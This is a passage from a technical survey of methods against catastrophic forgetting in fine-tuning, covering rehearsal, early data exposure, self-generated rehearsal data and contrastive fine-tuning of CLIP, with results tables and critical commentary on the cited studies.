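Kotha and Liang then tested rehearsal on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, where accuracy is a meaningful measure. They chose two skills they expected to be rare in Llama's training data. The first was web navigation, which the chat version of the model learned from human demonstrations in the WebLINX dataset. Without rehearsal, its accuracy was 32.86%. Mixing in general instruction data, as a substitute for Llama's unreleased training data, improved accuracy by up to 4.5%. Demonstrations from another web navigation dataset helped less, although they were closer to the task. Tuning weight decay without rehearsal gained less than 2%. The benchmark scores the model's outputs offline, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would complete a task on a live website.

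For the second test, they trained the pretrained-only version on 200 million tokens of Basque, a language that makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Rehearsing general web text raised accuracy by up to 2% on Basque questions that ask for the more plausible cause or consequence of an event. Rehearsal also helped with 40 million tokens of Basque. With more Basque text, rehearsal reduced the loss on Basque by less but still improved accuracy. A 2% gain on one set of questions is modest evidence, though it is consistent with the controlled experiments.

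Rehearsal takes more compute here, because the developer can't shorten a pretraining run that has already finished. The rehearsal text is added to the target data, as in Abbes and colleagues' runs, so a rehearsal fraction of $\rho$ again multiplies the number of steps by $1/(1-\rho)$, or by 4 when $\rho$ is 75%. Kotha and Liang consider this acceptable because fine-tuning rarely uses much compute. But the models with rehearsal also trained for longer, so the effect of rehearsal is harder to isolate than in the small models. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the web navigation result, because general instruction data helped more than additional demonstrations.

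### When rehearsal stops helping

Rehearsal's benefit to the new task depends on how much of the target data the model has already been trained on. In their mid-training experiments, Kotha and Liang moved some of the 4 million target tokens from the second stage to the first. When all the StarCoder data was in the second stage, the rehearsal fraction strongly affected the final loss. When 75% of it was in the first stage, rehearsal no longer helped and could increase the loss on code. Rehearsal also became much less useful for FineMath and Flan when some of their data was in the first stage.

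Both explanations for the benefit are consistent with this. If a model's pretraining data included some code, the change when fine-tuning begins is less abrupt. The model also has less left to learn from repeated passes over a small dataset, so it is less likely to overfit.

Kotha and Liang conclude that rehearsal is most likely to help when the target domain is scarce in pretraining. They base this on experiments that move data from the same domain between training stages. Scarcity may increase the benefit within a domain, but it doesn't predict which domain will benefit most. C4's filter removes pages that contain curly braces, and with them nearly all code, yet StarCoder had the smallest gains in data efficiency and tolerated the least rehearsal in fine-tuning.

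Combining rehearsal with earlier exposure to target data often worked better than rehearsal alone. For Flan, the best schedule using both had a data efficiency of 4.80, compared with 2.06 for rehearsal alone. On a logarithmic scale, where successive multipliers add, rehearsal alone achieved $\ln 2.06 / \ln 4.80$, or 46%, of the best schedule's gain for Flan and 67% for FineMath. For StarCoder, it achieved the whole gain, because the best schedule kept all the code for the second stage. A developer who can only change fine-tuning therefore misses about half the improvement for instructions and none for code, at least in these small models.

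### Putting the fine-tuning data into pretraining

The reverse of rehearsal is to mix some of the fine-tuning data into pretraining. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps a model keep a skill through further fine-tuning in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. This matters to developers who train a model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests and then release it for others to adapt.

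The experiments have three stages. The developer pretrains a model on C4, then post-trains it on a smaller dataset to give it a skill. A user then fine-tunes it on a different dataset, with no rehearsal or other protection for the skill. The post-training data were either Flan or MusicPile, a collection of texts about music. The last stage used Flan, MusicPile or ChemPile, a chemistry collection. The main model had 135 million parameters and was pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. A larger one had 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on 20 billion.

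The experiments varied $\lambda$, the share of the post-training dataset that also appeared once in pretraining. In the first experiment, $\lambda$ ranged from 0 to 1 for MusicPile datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. Even at $\lambda = 1$, the largest dataset made up about 3% of the pretraining data. Every model was then post-trained on the full dataset until its held-out loss stopped improving.

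After post-training, the models with and without early exposure had almost the same loss on music. After they were then fine-tuned on chemistry, those with more early exposure had a lower loss on music. A developer who tested the models only before the chemistry fine-tuning would have missed this difference.

In this experiment, the models with early exposure also trained on the music data more times, because post-training repeated the music data from pretraining. Feng and colleagues therefore ran another version in which every model trained on each music token exactly once, with a share $\lambda$ of the tokens in pretraining and the rest in post-training. Moving more of the music data into pretraining now gave a higher music loss immediately after post-training, but still a lower one after the chemistry stage, so the timing of exposure matters apart from the amount.

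They conclude that the best split lies between the extremes. But they also report that retention improved consistently as more data moved into pretraining, so an intermediate split seems best only if performance matters before the user's fine-tuning as well as after it.

To check that the advantage didn't depend on one choice of settings, they varied the learning rates and other settings in both later stages and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. At 135 million parameters, early exposure gave a better trade-off between keeping the skill and learning the user's task in all four combinations of datasets. At 1 billion parameters, the benefit remained for music but was no longer noticeable for Flan. Early exposure to Flan still helped preserve performance on C4, however. With Tulu 3, a more modern instruction dataset, the larger model did retain more after early exposure. The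 evidence for instruction following is therefore less consistent than for music.

*Mix Early, Forget Less* (2026) likewise reports that models forget less in later training when relevant data makes up a few percent of their pretraining data. Its experiments closely resemble those of Feng and colleagues, so it adds little independent support. NVIDIA's *Front-Loading Reasoning* tests early exposure at a much larger scale. NVIDIA pretrained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, varying the amount, diversity and quality of the reasoning data.

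### How early exposure could protect a skill

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network. In one direction of its input, the network multiplies the signal by $s = w_1 w_2$, one weight from each layer. If the correct multiplier is $\sigma$ and the input has variance $h$ in that direction, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

$$\Delta w_1 \propto h\,(\sigma - s)\,w_2, \qquad \Delta w_2 \propto h\,(\sigma - s)\,w_1.$$

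Suppose only the music data has signal in this direction. During ordinary pretraining, $h$ is zero, so the network doesn't learn the direction and both weights stay close to zero. When post-training on music begins, each weight's update is multiplied by the other weight, which is almost zero, so the network still barely learns to use the direction. Instead, it reduces its loss on music by changing directions it also uses for general text. Later fine-tuning on chemistry changes those shared directions again, and the network loses the music skill.

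If pretraining includes some music, $h$ is positive from the start and the network can learn the direction that only music uses. Post-training then builds on it. The chemistry data has no signal in that direction, so $h$ is zero again and fine-tuning doesn't change those weights. This also explains why post-training does less damage to general abilities after early exposure, since the network relies less on changing shared directions.

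This proof covers a simplified network and assumes that the user's data does not overlap with the specialized directions. Chemistry and music texts share much of their vocabulary and grammar, so the separation can only be partial in a real language model.

A test on OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gives indirect support. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned its instruction-trained version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 of its earlier instruction examples. The loss rose less on familiar examples, meaning those the pretrained model had already predicted well. These examples might just be easier, so the researchers also compared familiar and unfamiliar examples that the instruction-trained model predicted equally well before the chemistry stage. Loss still rose only about a quarter as much on the familiar ones. But the researchers couldn't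 vary OLMo's pretraining data, and the fact that a model predicts an example well doesn't prove that it trained on similar text.

### Replacing or complementing rehearsal

Whether early exposure can replace rehearsal depends on the goal of rehearsal. If the goal is a lower loss on the new task, Kotha and Liang's results suggest that it largely can, since rehearsal stopped helping when most of the target data was already in pretraining.

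Feng and colleagues instead tested whether rehearsal could help a model keep a skill through later fine-tuning. They mixed C4 into the post-training stage and left the user's fine-tuning unchanged, with no rehearsal. In the 135-million-parameter model, 1% rehearsal improved retention of the skill, both on its own and when added to early exposure.

In the larger, 1-billion-parameter model, rehearsal at 1% or 10% added almost nothing to the retention that early exposure provided. Feng and colleagues consider this consistent with Kotha and Liang's finding that rehearsal matters less when pretraining already includes target data. But rehearsal also had little effect without early exposure, so that finding can't fully explain the result. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved retention of the skill in this model with or without early exposure, though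 it often worsened performance on C4.

Rehearsal still served its original purpose in the larger model. It preserved performance on C4 during post-training and often improved it slightly, even after early exposure. A developer who controls pretraining can therefore combine the two methods, using early exposure to make the new skill more durable and rehearsal to protect general abilities. Someone who downloads a finished model, or who collects the new data only after pretraining, can't use early exposure.

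## Rehearsal when the pretraining data is unavailable

Companies that release a model's weights usually keep its training data private, so most people who fine-tune such a model can't rehearse the original text. They can instead use public text that resembles it, or text the model generates.

### Public text as a stand-in

A public substitute for the pretraining data can be small. In *GeRe*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) picked about 1,000 random texts of the kind used in pretraining and rehearsed the same set throughout a series of new tasks, including a fixed share of these texts in every batch. Before fine-tuning, they ran the texts through the original model and recorded the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each value in its last layer. Their loss is zero as long as each value stays in the same band as in the original model (above $m+\sigma$, below $m-\sigma$ or in between).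 They report that this preserved both general abilities and skills from earlier tasks in the series, although they rehearsed no data from those tasks.

A loss of this kind makes the model keep its old response to a text without making it learn the text, which matters when the substitute differs from the original data. In the chip-description experiment by Marek and colleagues, such a substitute worked with a KL penalty but did harm with the next-token loss. Next-token training on substitute data can still help with the new task, as Kotha and Liang found for web navigation.

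### Sampling from the model

A language model can also generate text resembling its training data. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning and sample from it one token at a time at temperature 1, so each token is drawn with the probability the model assigns it. Each sequence begins with a token that identifies the pretraining dataset. With a generic start token, the model would have to split its probability between datasets, and its measured loss on old text would rise even if it had forgotten nothing.

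The first test of rehearsal with self-generated examples used a 2-million-parameter model that learned four digit tasks in turn: addition, reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1,000. Without rehearsal, the model completely forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one, but with self-generated examples it forgot nothing. This is an easy case, because a modest number of samples covers everything the model has learned.

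Their 205-million-parameter model, fine-tuned on mathematical text, was the harder case. A KL penalty on self-generated text prevented forgetting about as well as one on the real web text, and the next-token loss did slightly worse. By default, they use one rehearsal sequence for every four new ones, a rehearsal fraction of 20%. To keep forgetting low in this case, they gave the rehearsal loss a weight of 10 and used a low learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

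Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, found that self-generated text worked better than the real data. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a small model with public pretraining data, on about 400,000 mathematics problems. The general score in this table averages four sets of benchmarks, and GSM8K is a test of grade-school mathematics:

| Rehearsal data | General score | GSM8K |
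|---|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 29.50 | 1.59 |
| None | 23.55 | 29.49 |
| Real pretraining text, 400,000 samples | 24.73 | 15.09 |
| Self-generated text, same number | 27.38 | 26.00 |
| Self-generated text, half as many | 28.24 | 29.34 |

Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that real pretraining text is noisier than self-generated text. But nearly nine tenths of the gap in general score between the real text and the best self-generated mix comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the real text scored 10.69 and the self-generated mix scored 23.19. They also chose the best amount of self-generated text from these results but tried only one amount of real text. Together with Marek and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that a base model's own text can replace its pretraining data, but weaker evidence that it is better.

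### Models trained to chat

It is less obvious how to sample from an instruction-tuned model, which normally writes only replies. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the beginning-of-text token, and it still produced text like pretraining data, such as the start of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. When they fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 chip-description examples, a KL penalty on such samples almost eliminated forgetting, as it had with the public substitute.

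They measured forgetting there with three multiple-choice benchmarks, which may miss much of the damage to a chat model. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 short questions and answers about new facts. Accuracy on MMLU, which they scored from the probabilities of the answer options, fell by only 0.4 points on average, but accuracy on four tests where the model had to write an answer fell by 35 points. The median reply to IFEval's instructions shrank from 190 words to 20, so a request for a letter might get a single sentence. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers that the scoring program couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. Such formatting failures may also explain part of Bansal and Sanghavi's result on that benchmark.

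Shi, Kou and Zhou then compared several kinds of rehearsal data, mixed one to one with the new examples. The average drop covers five benchmarks and counts any gain as zero. All figures are averages over three models and two subject areas:

| Rehearsal data | Loss | Average drop | Change on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.1 | −44.9 |
| Text sampled from the start token | KL penalty | 9.2 | −14.2 |
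| Public instructions, with the dataset's answers | Next-token | 7.5 | −7.4 |
| Public instructions, with the model's own answers | Next-token | 3.1 | −4.0 |
| Public instructions, with the model's own answers | KL penalty | 2.4 | −2.6 |

The models learned the new facts about equally well in every case. Text sampled from the start token removed two thirds of the forgetting but left a substantial drop, probably because it contains no conversations. Using the model's own answers also helped, since the dataset's answers to the same instructions led to more than twice as much forgetting under the same loss.

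The experiment doesn't reproduce Marek and colleagues' full method because it used a rehearsal weight of 0.25, chosen in trials of the model's own answers. The benchmarks also resemble the rehearsed instructions, which covered instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. Shi, Kou and Zhou note that they didn't test abilities outside this mix, such as safety behavior and the use of long documents.

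### What rehearsal data can't fix

Good rehearsal data doesn't help a model that has no spare capacity for new material. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so their 6-million-parameter model could hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes of what it learned from 100 billion tokens. When they fine-tuned such heavily trained models on Spanish with a weak KL penalty, the models reached the target loss but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the models forgot less but often failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but adding rehearsal made a bigger difference than adding parameters.

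The learning rate affects forgetting even when neither capacity nor rehearsal data is the limiting factor. To isolate this effect, Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models at different learning rates until all had an English loss of 3.2, then fine-tuned them at different rates until all had the same loss on Spanish. A high learning rate in pretraining and a low one in fine-tuning led to the least forgetting, with or without a KL penalty on old data.

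A smaller learning rate may raise the old loss less because of that loss's curvature. Near the minimum of the old loss, each step raises it by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The number of steps needed grows only as $1/\eta$, so the total increase is roughly proportional to $\eta$.

Rehearsal adds a gradient that pulls the model back, but each large step can overshoot before the next one corrects it. Lowering $\eta$ shrinks the overshoot and leaves only the change that the new task requires. This fits the diminishing returns observed at very low learning rates. Pretraining with a high learning rate tends to end in flatter regions of the loss landscape, where each fine-tuning step does less damage.

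Rehearsal makes high learning rates usable. Marek and colleagues reached the same Spanish loss in much less time with a high rate and rehearsal, without the heavy forgetting that a high rate causes on its own. Most of their experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, so the size of these effects in large models is uncertain.

### Self-Synthesized Rehearsal

A year before Bansal and Sanghavi's paper, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, generated rehearsal data from examples. Their method is for a model that learns several tasks in sequence, and it has three steps:

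1. The base model, which has had no fine-tuning, reads two sample instructions with their answers and writes a new pair in the same style. Fine-tuned models are often worse at imitating examples.
2. The latest fine-tuned model discards the base model's answer and writes its own, so that the pair reflects what it has learned since.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the pairs into 20 groups by similarity, and the researchers keep those nearest the center of each group. These pairs join the training data for all later tasks.

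They trained Llama-2-7b on five tasks in turn, including summarization and translation, with 2,000 examples of each. The final score measures word overlap with reference answers, averaged over the five tasks and three task orders. It was 19.0 without rehearsal, 50.3 when they rehearsed 10% of the real examples, and 52.2 when they rehearsed synthetic examples. Training on all five tasks at once gave 53.1. Synthetic rehearsal also did far better than two kinds of weight regularization.

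The method still needs some examples to imitate, and the main experiments took them from 1% of the real data. New examples of the same tasks worked almost as well. The second step mattered more than the source of the examples, because leaving it out lowered the scores. Rehearsing real instructions also worked better when the latest model rewrote the answers, which agrees with the later finding by Shi, Kou and Zhou.

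### Reconstructing a model's instruction data

Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, generated 100,000 user requests without using any examples. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible request. Marek and colleagues later questioned whether chat models can do this reliably, because developers usually train them only on the assistant's replies.

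Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each generated three answers to every request. The same three models scored all nine answers on a five-point scale, and the answer with the highest average score went into the dataset. Ding and Wang then fine-tuned Llama on a mix of 83% reconstructed data and 17% private medical questions and answers.

The model's average on four general benchmarks was 39.21, against 39.00 before fine-tuning. When each of eight public instruction datasets was used in place of the reconstructed one, the average ranged from 35.91 to 38.81. A simpler version of the method, in which Llama answered each request once with no scoring, got 38.81, the same as the best public dataset. The full method's small advantage therefore came from choosing among several answers, some of them by other models. Ding and Wang report no scores for a model fine-tuned on medical data alone and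 no scores on medical questions, so their results don't show how much forgetting there was to prevent or how much medicine the model learned.

### Rare knowledge and repeated errors

A model's samples mostly contain what it writes often. If a topic makes up a share $f$ of its output, the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss it is

$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-fn}.$$

A topic that comes up once in 100,000 samples has a 67% chance of being absent from 40,000 of them and a 2% chance of being absent from 400,000. In Bansal and Sanghavi's experiments, the general score was 27.6 with about 40,000 samples and 27.4 with 400,000, so it didn't reflect any loss of rare topics. Small samples of real pretraining text miss rare topics too. Self-generated text is worse only if it is narrower than the original, which can happen because of how it is sampled. Bansal and Sanghavi, for example, excluded the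 least likely tokens at each step, which together made up roughly 5% of the probability.

Models can also be much more capable in a subject than their samples suggest. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) drew 256,000 samples from 16 models using neutral openings such as "Actually," and no chat format. Over half the text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models was about programming or mathematics, and less than 0.2% was about law, yet these models don't necessarily do worse than others on legal benchmarks. At that rate, 10,000 samples would include fewer than 20 about law. Instruction tuning seems to narrow the range further. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), an instruction-tuned model's responses to an open-ended prompt covered fewer topics than its base model's in every domain tested.

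None of these studies fine-tuned a model with self-generated rehearsal and then compared how well it retained rare and common facts. Such a comparison could use the method in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which grades facts from "highly known" to "unknown" by how consistently a model answers correctly when the examples in the prompt change.

The indirect evidence is mixed. When Bansal and Sanghavi fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical questions, its score fell from 45.0 to 35.8 on competition mathematics and from 49.0 to 43.4 on difficult science questions. With self-generated text, the mathematics score rose to 51.7, but the science score rose only to 44.4. Huang and colleagues saw a similar difference in Alpaca-7b, where synthetic rehearsal recovered 89% of the lost win rate in open-ended answers but only 43% of the lost MMLU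 accuracy. Rehearsing real instruction data recovered no more of the MMLU loss, so the problem there may be that instruction data, real or synthetic, draws on little factual knowledge.

Some evidence also suggests that rehearsal can protect facts the rehearsal data doesn't contain. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) reports that mixing in random or generic text greatly reduced the forgetting of recently memorized facts. However, the method can add this text while the model first learns the facts, which someone who downloads a finished model can't do.

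Self-generated text also repeats the model's errors. In principle, training on it only preserves them. If a model answers a question wrongly 30% of the time, 30% of its sampled answers will be wrong, and training on them keeps the rate at 30%. This does harm when fine-tuning is meant to correct those errors. When Bansal and Sanghavi rehearsed OLMo's own answers to the mathematics problems it was learning to solve, its GSM8K accuracy was 19.7%, compared with 29.5% without rehearsal. Some samples are also useless. Kwon and Zou found long repetitions in 1.9% of DeepSeek's samples and 10.3% of Qwen's, and the repetitions nearly always continued until the length limit.

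Developers can counter the narrowness by prompting for what they want to keep. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, did this when teaching Welsh and terminal use to Nemotron 3 Super, an open 120-billion-parameter model. He had the original model answer chat and instruction prompts, with and without written reasoning, and added some of its public training data. Text from the original model made up 22% of the examples. Accuracy on a Welsh version of a science test rose from 54% to 72%, while the score on the GSM8K math test went from 93.6% to 94.0%. These scores are only for the original and fine-tuned models, so we can't tell from them how much of the retention came from rehearsal. This prompting also protects only the abilities that a developer thinks to ask for.

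## Fine-tuning CLIP with its own contrastive loss

GPT-1's fine-tuning added the pretraining objective to the task loss as an auxiliary loss. This auxiliary loss was computed on the new task's text, so it needed no pretraining data. With CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and captions, the pretraining loss can replace the task loss if a developer writes the labels of an image dataset as captions.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

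CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder $f$ turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder $g$ turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained both on about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, measured as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the contrastive loss is

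$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model picks the right caption for image $i$ from all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it picks the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. At $\tau = 0.01$, for example, if one caption is 0.05 more similar to an image than another, it is $e^5$, or about 150, times as probable.

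A model trained this way can classify images without any labeled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. As *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) describes it, the user writes a caption $T_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model chooses the class whose caption is most similar to the image:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k \; \cos\bigl(f(x),\, g(T_k)\bigr).$$

ImageNet contains more than a million photos in 1,000 classes. ViT-B/16, the medium-sized CLIP model used in most of the experiments below, classifies 68.3% of ImageNet's test images correctly in this way.

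Standard fine-tuning raises that figure to about 81%. It adds a linear layer with one output per class to the image encoder, usually initializes that layer from the caption embeddings, and trains both with cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. Training does not use the text encoder. The resulting classifier can only predict the classes it was fine-tuned on, and it is often less accurate than the original model on unusual images of those classes.

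### Labels as captions

Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, proposed going on with the contrastive loss instead. Their method, FLYP, repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of labeled images and turn each label into a caption, using a template picked at random from a list (for example, "a photo of a small dog").
2. Encode the images with $f$ and the captions with $g$.
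3. Compute the contrastive loss on the batch, as in pretraining.
4. Update both encoders to lower it.

The fine-tuned model then classifies images by the zero-shot rule, using its updated encoders. FLYP uses no pretraining data, so its loss does not directly preserve what CLIP learned about other images.

The contrastive loss assumes that each image has one correct caption in the batch, which is nearly true of web pairs but not of class labels. Suppose a batch has two dog images, both captioned "a photo of a dog", and one cat image captioned "a photo of a cat". The two dog captions are identical, so they always get the same probability, which can't exceed 1/2. The image-to-text loss for each dog image therefore can't fall below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, however well the model recognizes dogs, while the loss for the cat image can approach zero.

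This flaw turns out to do less harm than one might expect. Write $s_d$ and $s_c$ for the dog image's similarities to the dog and cat captions, already divided by $\tau$. Its image-to-text loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_d}}{2e^{s_d}+e^{s_c}} \;=\; \ln 2 \;-\; \log\frac{2e^{s_d}}{2e^{s_d}+e^{s_c}}.$$

The last term is an ordinary classification loss for "dog", with dogs counted twice because two of the three captions are dog captions. The $\ln 2$ is a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The text-to-image half of the loss treats each dog photo in turn as the only correct match for the dog caption. If the two photos get probabilities $a$ and $b$, which add up to at most 1, their losses total $-\ln(ab)$. This total is smallest, at $2\ln 2$, when $a = b = 1/2$. This half of the loss therefore encourages the two photos to be equally similar to the caption, which an ordinary classification loss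 doesn't do.

FLYP makes no correction for duplicate captions in a batch. In a batch of 512 ImageNet photos, an image has about a 40% chance of sharing its class with another. With two classes and 256 images, each caption appears about 128 times, and the lowest possible loss rises to about $\ln 128 \approx 4.85$. When Goyal and colleagues removed the duplicates from the loss on a two-class task, detecting tumors in tissue images, accuracy fell by 1.3 points. They took this as a sign that fine-tuning should match pretraining exactly. Another possible reason is that removing the duplicates leaves one correct caption competing with about 128 wrong ones, which changes the balance between the classes.

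### Accuracy on familiar and shifted images

Goyal and colleagues compared FLYP with linear probing, which trains only the new linear layer, and with three ways of fine-tuning by cross-entropy: standard fine-tuning, L2-SP and LP-FT. L2-SP adds a penalty on the squared distance of the weights from their pretrained values. LP-FT does linear probing first and then fine-tunes everything, so that a poorly fitted output layer doesn't distort the pretrained features early on.

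They fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on five datasets with the same classes but different pictures. ImageNet-V2 is a new sample gathered much like the original test set. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-A contains photos that standard models get wrong. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings. Two more tests came from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts. In iWildCam, the model identifies animals in pictures from automatic cameras, and the shifted test set comes from other cameras. In FMoW, it identifies land use in satellite images, and the shifted test set comes from other years, with accuracy reported for the worst region. The iWildCam scores are F1 scores averaged over classes, and all others are accuracies in percent:

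| Method | ImageNet | Its five shifts | iWildCam | Shifted | FMoW | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 58.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Linear probing | 79.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 | 57.9 | 48.6 | 35.3 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
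| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |

FLYP had the best or joint best score on all three familiar test sets. On shifted images, it beat standard fine-tuning by an average of 4.2 points over the seven datasets, but nearly all of that gain came from ImageNet's five shifts. The difference on shifted iWildCam images was 0.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.2 for FLYP. FLYP had no overall advantage over LP-FT on shifted images. It did slightly better on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and worse on renditions and drawings.

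The average over the five ImageNet shifts also hides some drops in accuracy. FLYP scored 1.5 points above zero-shot CLIP, but only because it gained 11 points on ImageNet-V2, the set most like the training data. On the other four, the average fell from 57.9% before fine-tuning to 57.0%. The largest drop was on renditions, from 77.7% to 71.4%.

With model averaging, FLYP also took the lead on ImageNet's shifts. Goyal and colleagues averaged each fine-tuned model's weights with the original's, in the proportion that gave the best accuracy on familiar validation images. On ImageNet's shifts this helped standard fine-tuning most, by 6.5 points, compared with 3.0 for FLYP and 1.3 for LP-FT:

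| Method, after averaging | ImageNet | Its five shifts | iWildCam | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 82.5 | 61.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| L2-SP | 82.2 | 61.4 | 48.6 | 35.3 |
| LP-FT | 82.1 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 35.7 |
| FLYP | 82.9 | 63.2 | 52.5 | 37.1 |

L2-SP's detailed scores on the five shifts average 61.4; the paper's summary table gives 58.9, which is its score on ObjectNet alone. The abstract's claim that FLYP beats LP-FT by more than a point on shifted images holds only after weight averaging. Averaging didn't help any method on FMoW. With averaging and a larger CLIP model, FLYP scored 46.0 on shifted iWildCam images, against 43.3 for the previous leader, which averaged more than 70 models and used a slightly different architecture.

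FLYP's advantage was clearest in some of the tests with few examples. In classifying sentences shown as images as positive or negative, FLYP scored 68.0% with 32 examples per class, compared with 63.6% for LP-FT and 60.5% for zero-shot CLIP. Its lead over LP-FT was similar with a larger CLIP model, 75.5% to 71.3%. But with four examples per class, all the methods scored about 61%. On the tumor task, FLYP led by 66.9% to 63.1% with four examples, but the scores had an uncertainty of about 5 points even after 50 repetitions. With 16 examples, it led LP-FT by 4.7 points, and the results varied less.

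### What the ablations isolate

FLYP differs from standard fine-tuning in several ways at once. It uses another loss, trains the text encoder as well, and varies the wording of the captions. Goyal and colleagues changed these one at a time. On iWildCam, the effects in F1 points were:

| Change to FLYP | Familiar cameras | Other cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy instead of the contrastive loss, both encoders trained | −2 | −0.6 |
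| Contrastive loss, text encoder frozen | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| Cross-entropy added to the contrastive loss with equal weight | −2.64 | −0.5 |

Training the text encoder isn't enough without the contrastive loss, and the contrastive loss helps much less if the text encoder stays fixed. The drops on familiar cameras are much larger than the noise, but most of those on other cameras are not. Giving cross-entropy ten times the weight lowered performance to roughly that of standard fine-tuning. On FMoW, adding cross-entropy with equal weight raised accuracy on familiar images by 0.5 points and lowered it on shifted ones by 1.3.

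FLYP did as well with the single caption template "a photo of a" as with 80 templates. Halving the batch size lowered accuracy by about a percentage point on ImageNet's distribution shifts and by half a point on FMoW's, but didn't change the iWildCam result.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that no single change accounts for the gains and that FLYP works because it matches pretraining exactly, though they call the reason an open question. FLYP still departs from pretraining by replacing varied web captions with class names and using much smaller batches. Unlike the cross-entropy version that trains both encoders, the contrastive loss has a text-to-image half, and its image-to-text half compares each image only with the classes in the batch, about 400 of ImageNet's 1,000. None of the ablations separates the effects of these two differences. A better test of the matching hypothesis would be to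 fine-tune an image encoder pretrained with cross-entropy. If matching explains the gains, the contrastive loss should have no advantage there.

### Adding broader image-text pairs

Tests on ImageNet's classes don't show most of what CLIP forgets during FLYP. In *Anchor-based Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language Models*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on ten other classification tasks, including flowers, aircraft, food, textures and satellite images. Average accuracy on these tasks was 66.6% for zero-shot CLIP and 48.6% after FLYP. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 36.8% on flowers and from 27.1% to 8.7% on aircraft. LP-FT caused slightly less forgetting than FLYP, and standard fine-tuning caused much more. The pretraining loss alone evidently doesn't preserve CLIP's knowledge of things outside the new dataset.

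Their explanation is that class names contain too little information. A web caption may mention an object's color, surroundings and activity, whereas "a photo of a meerkat" describes every meerkat photo in the same way. Fine-tuning then draws all of them toward one point and discards whatever else distinguished them. Han and colleagues therefore added two kinds of richer pairs, which they call anchors:

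- For each ImageNet photo, a captioning model called BLIP2 writes a description, such as "a meerkat standing on a dirty road".
- For each ImageNet photo, a search finds the most similar caption in CC3M, a public collection of web images and captions, and adds that caption together with its own image.

The second kind is rehearsal with a stand-in for the pretraining data. The first applies the pretraining objective to new images with better text. The full method adds three contrastive losses with equal weights,

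$$L = L_{\text{class names}} + L_{\text{descriptions}} + L_{\text{retrieved pairs}},$$

and its results, in percent, were:

| Method | ImageNet | Its five shifts | Ten other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 58.4 | 66.6 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.6 | 35.7 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 59.4 | 48.6 |
| FLYP with descriptions | 82.6 | 60.7 | 54.3 |
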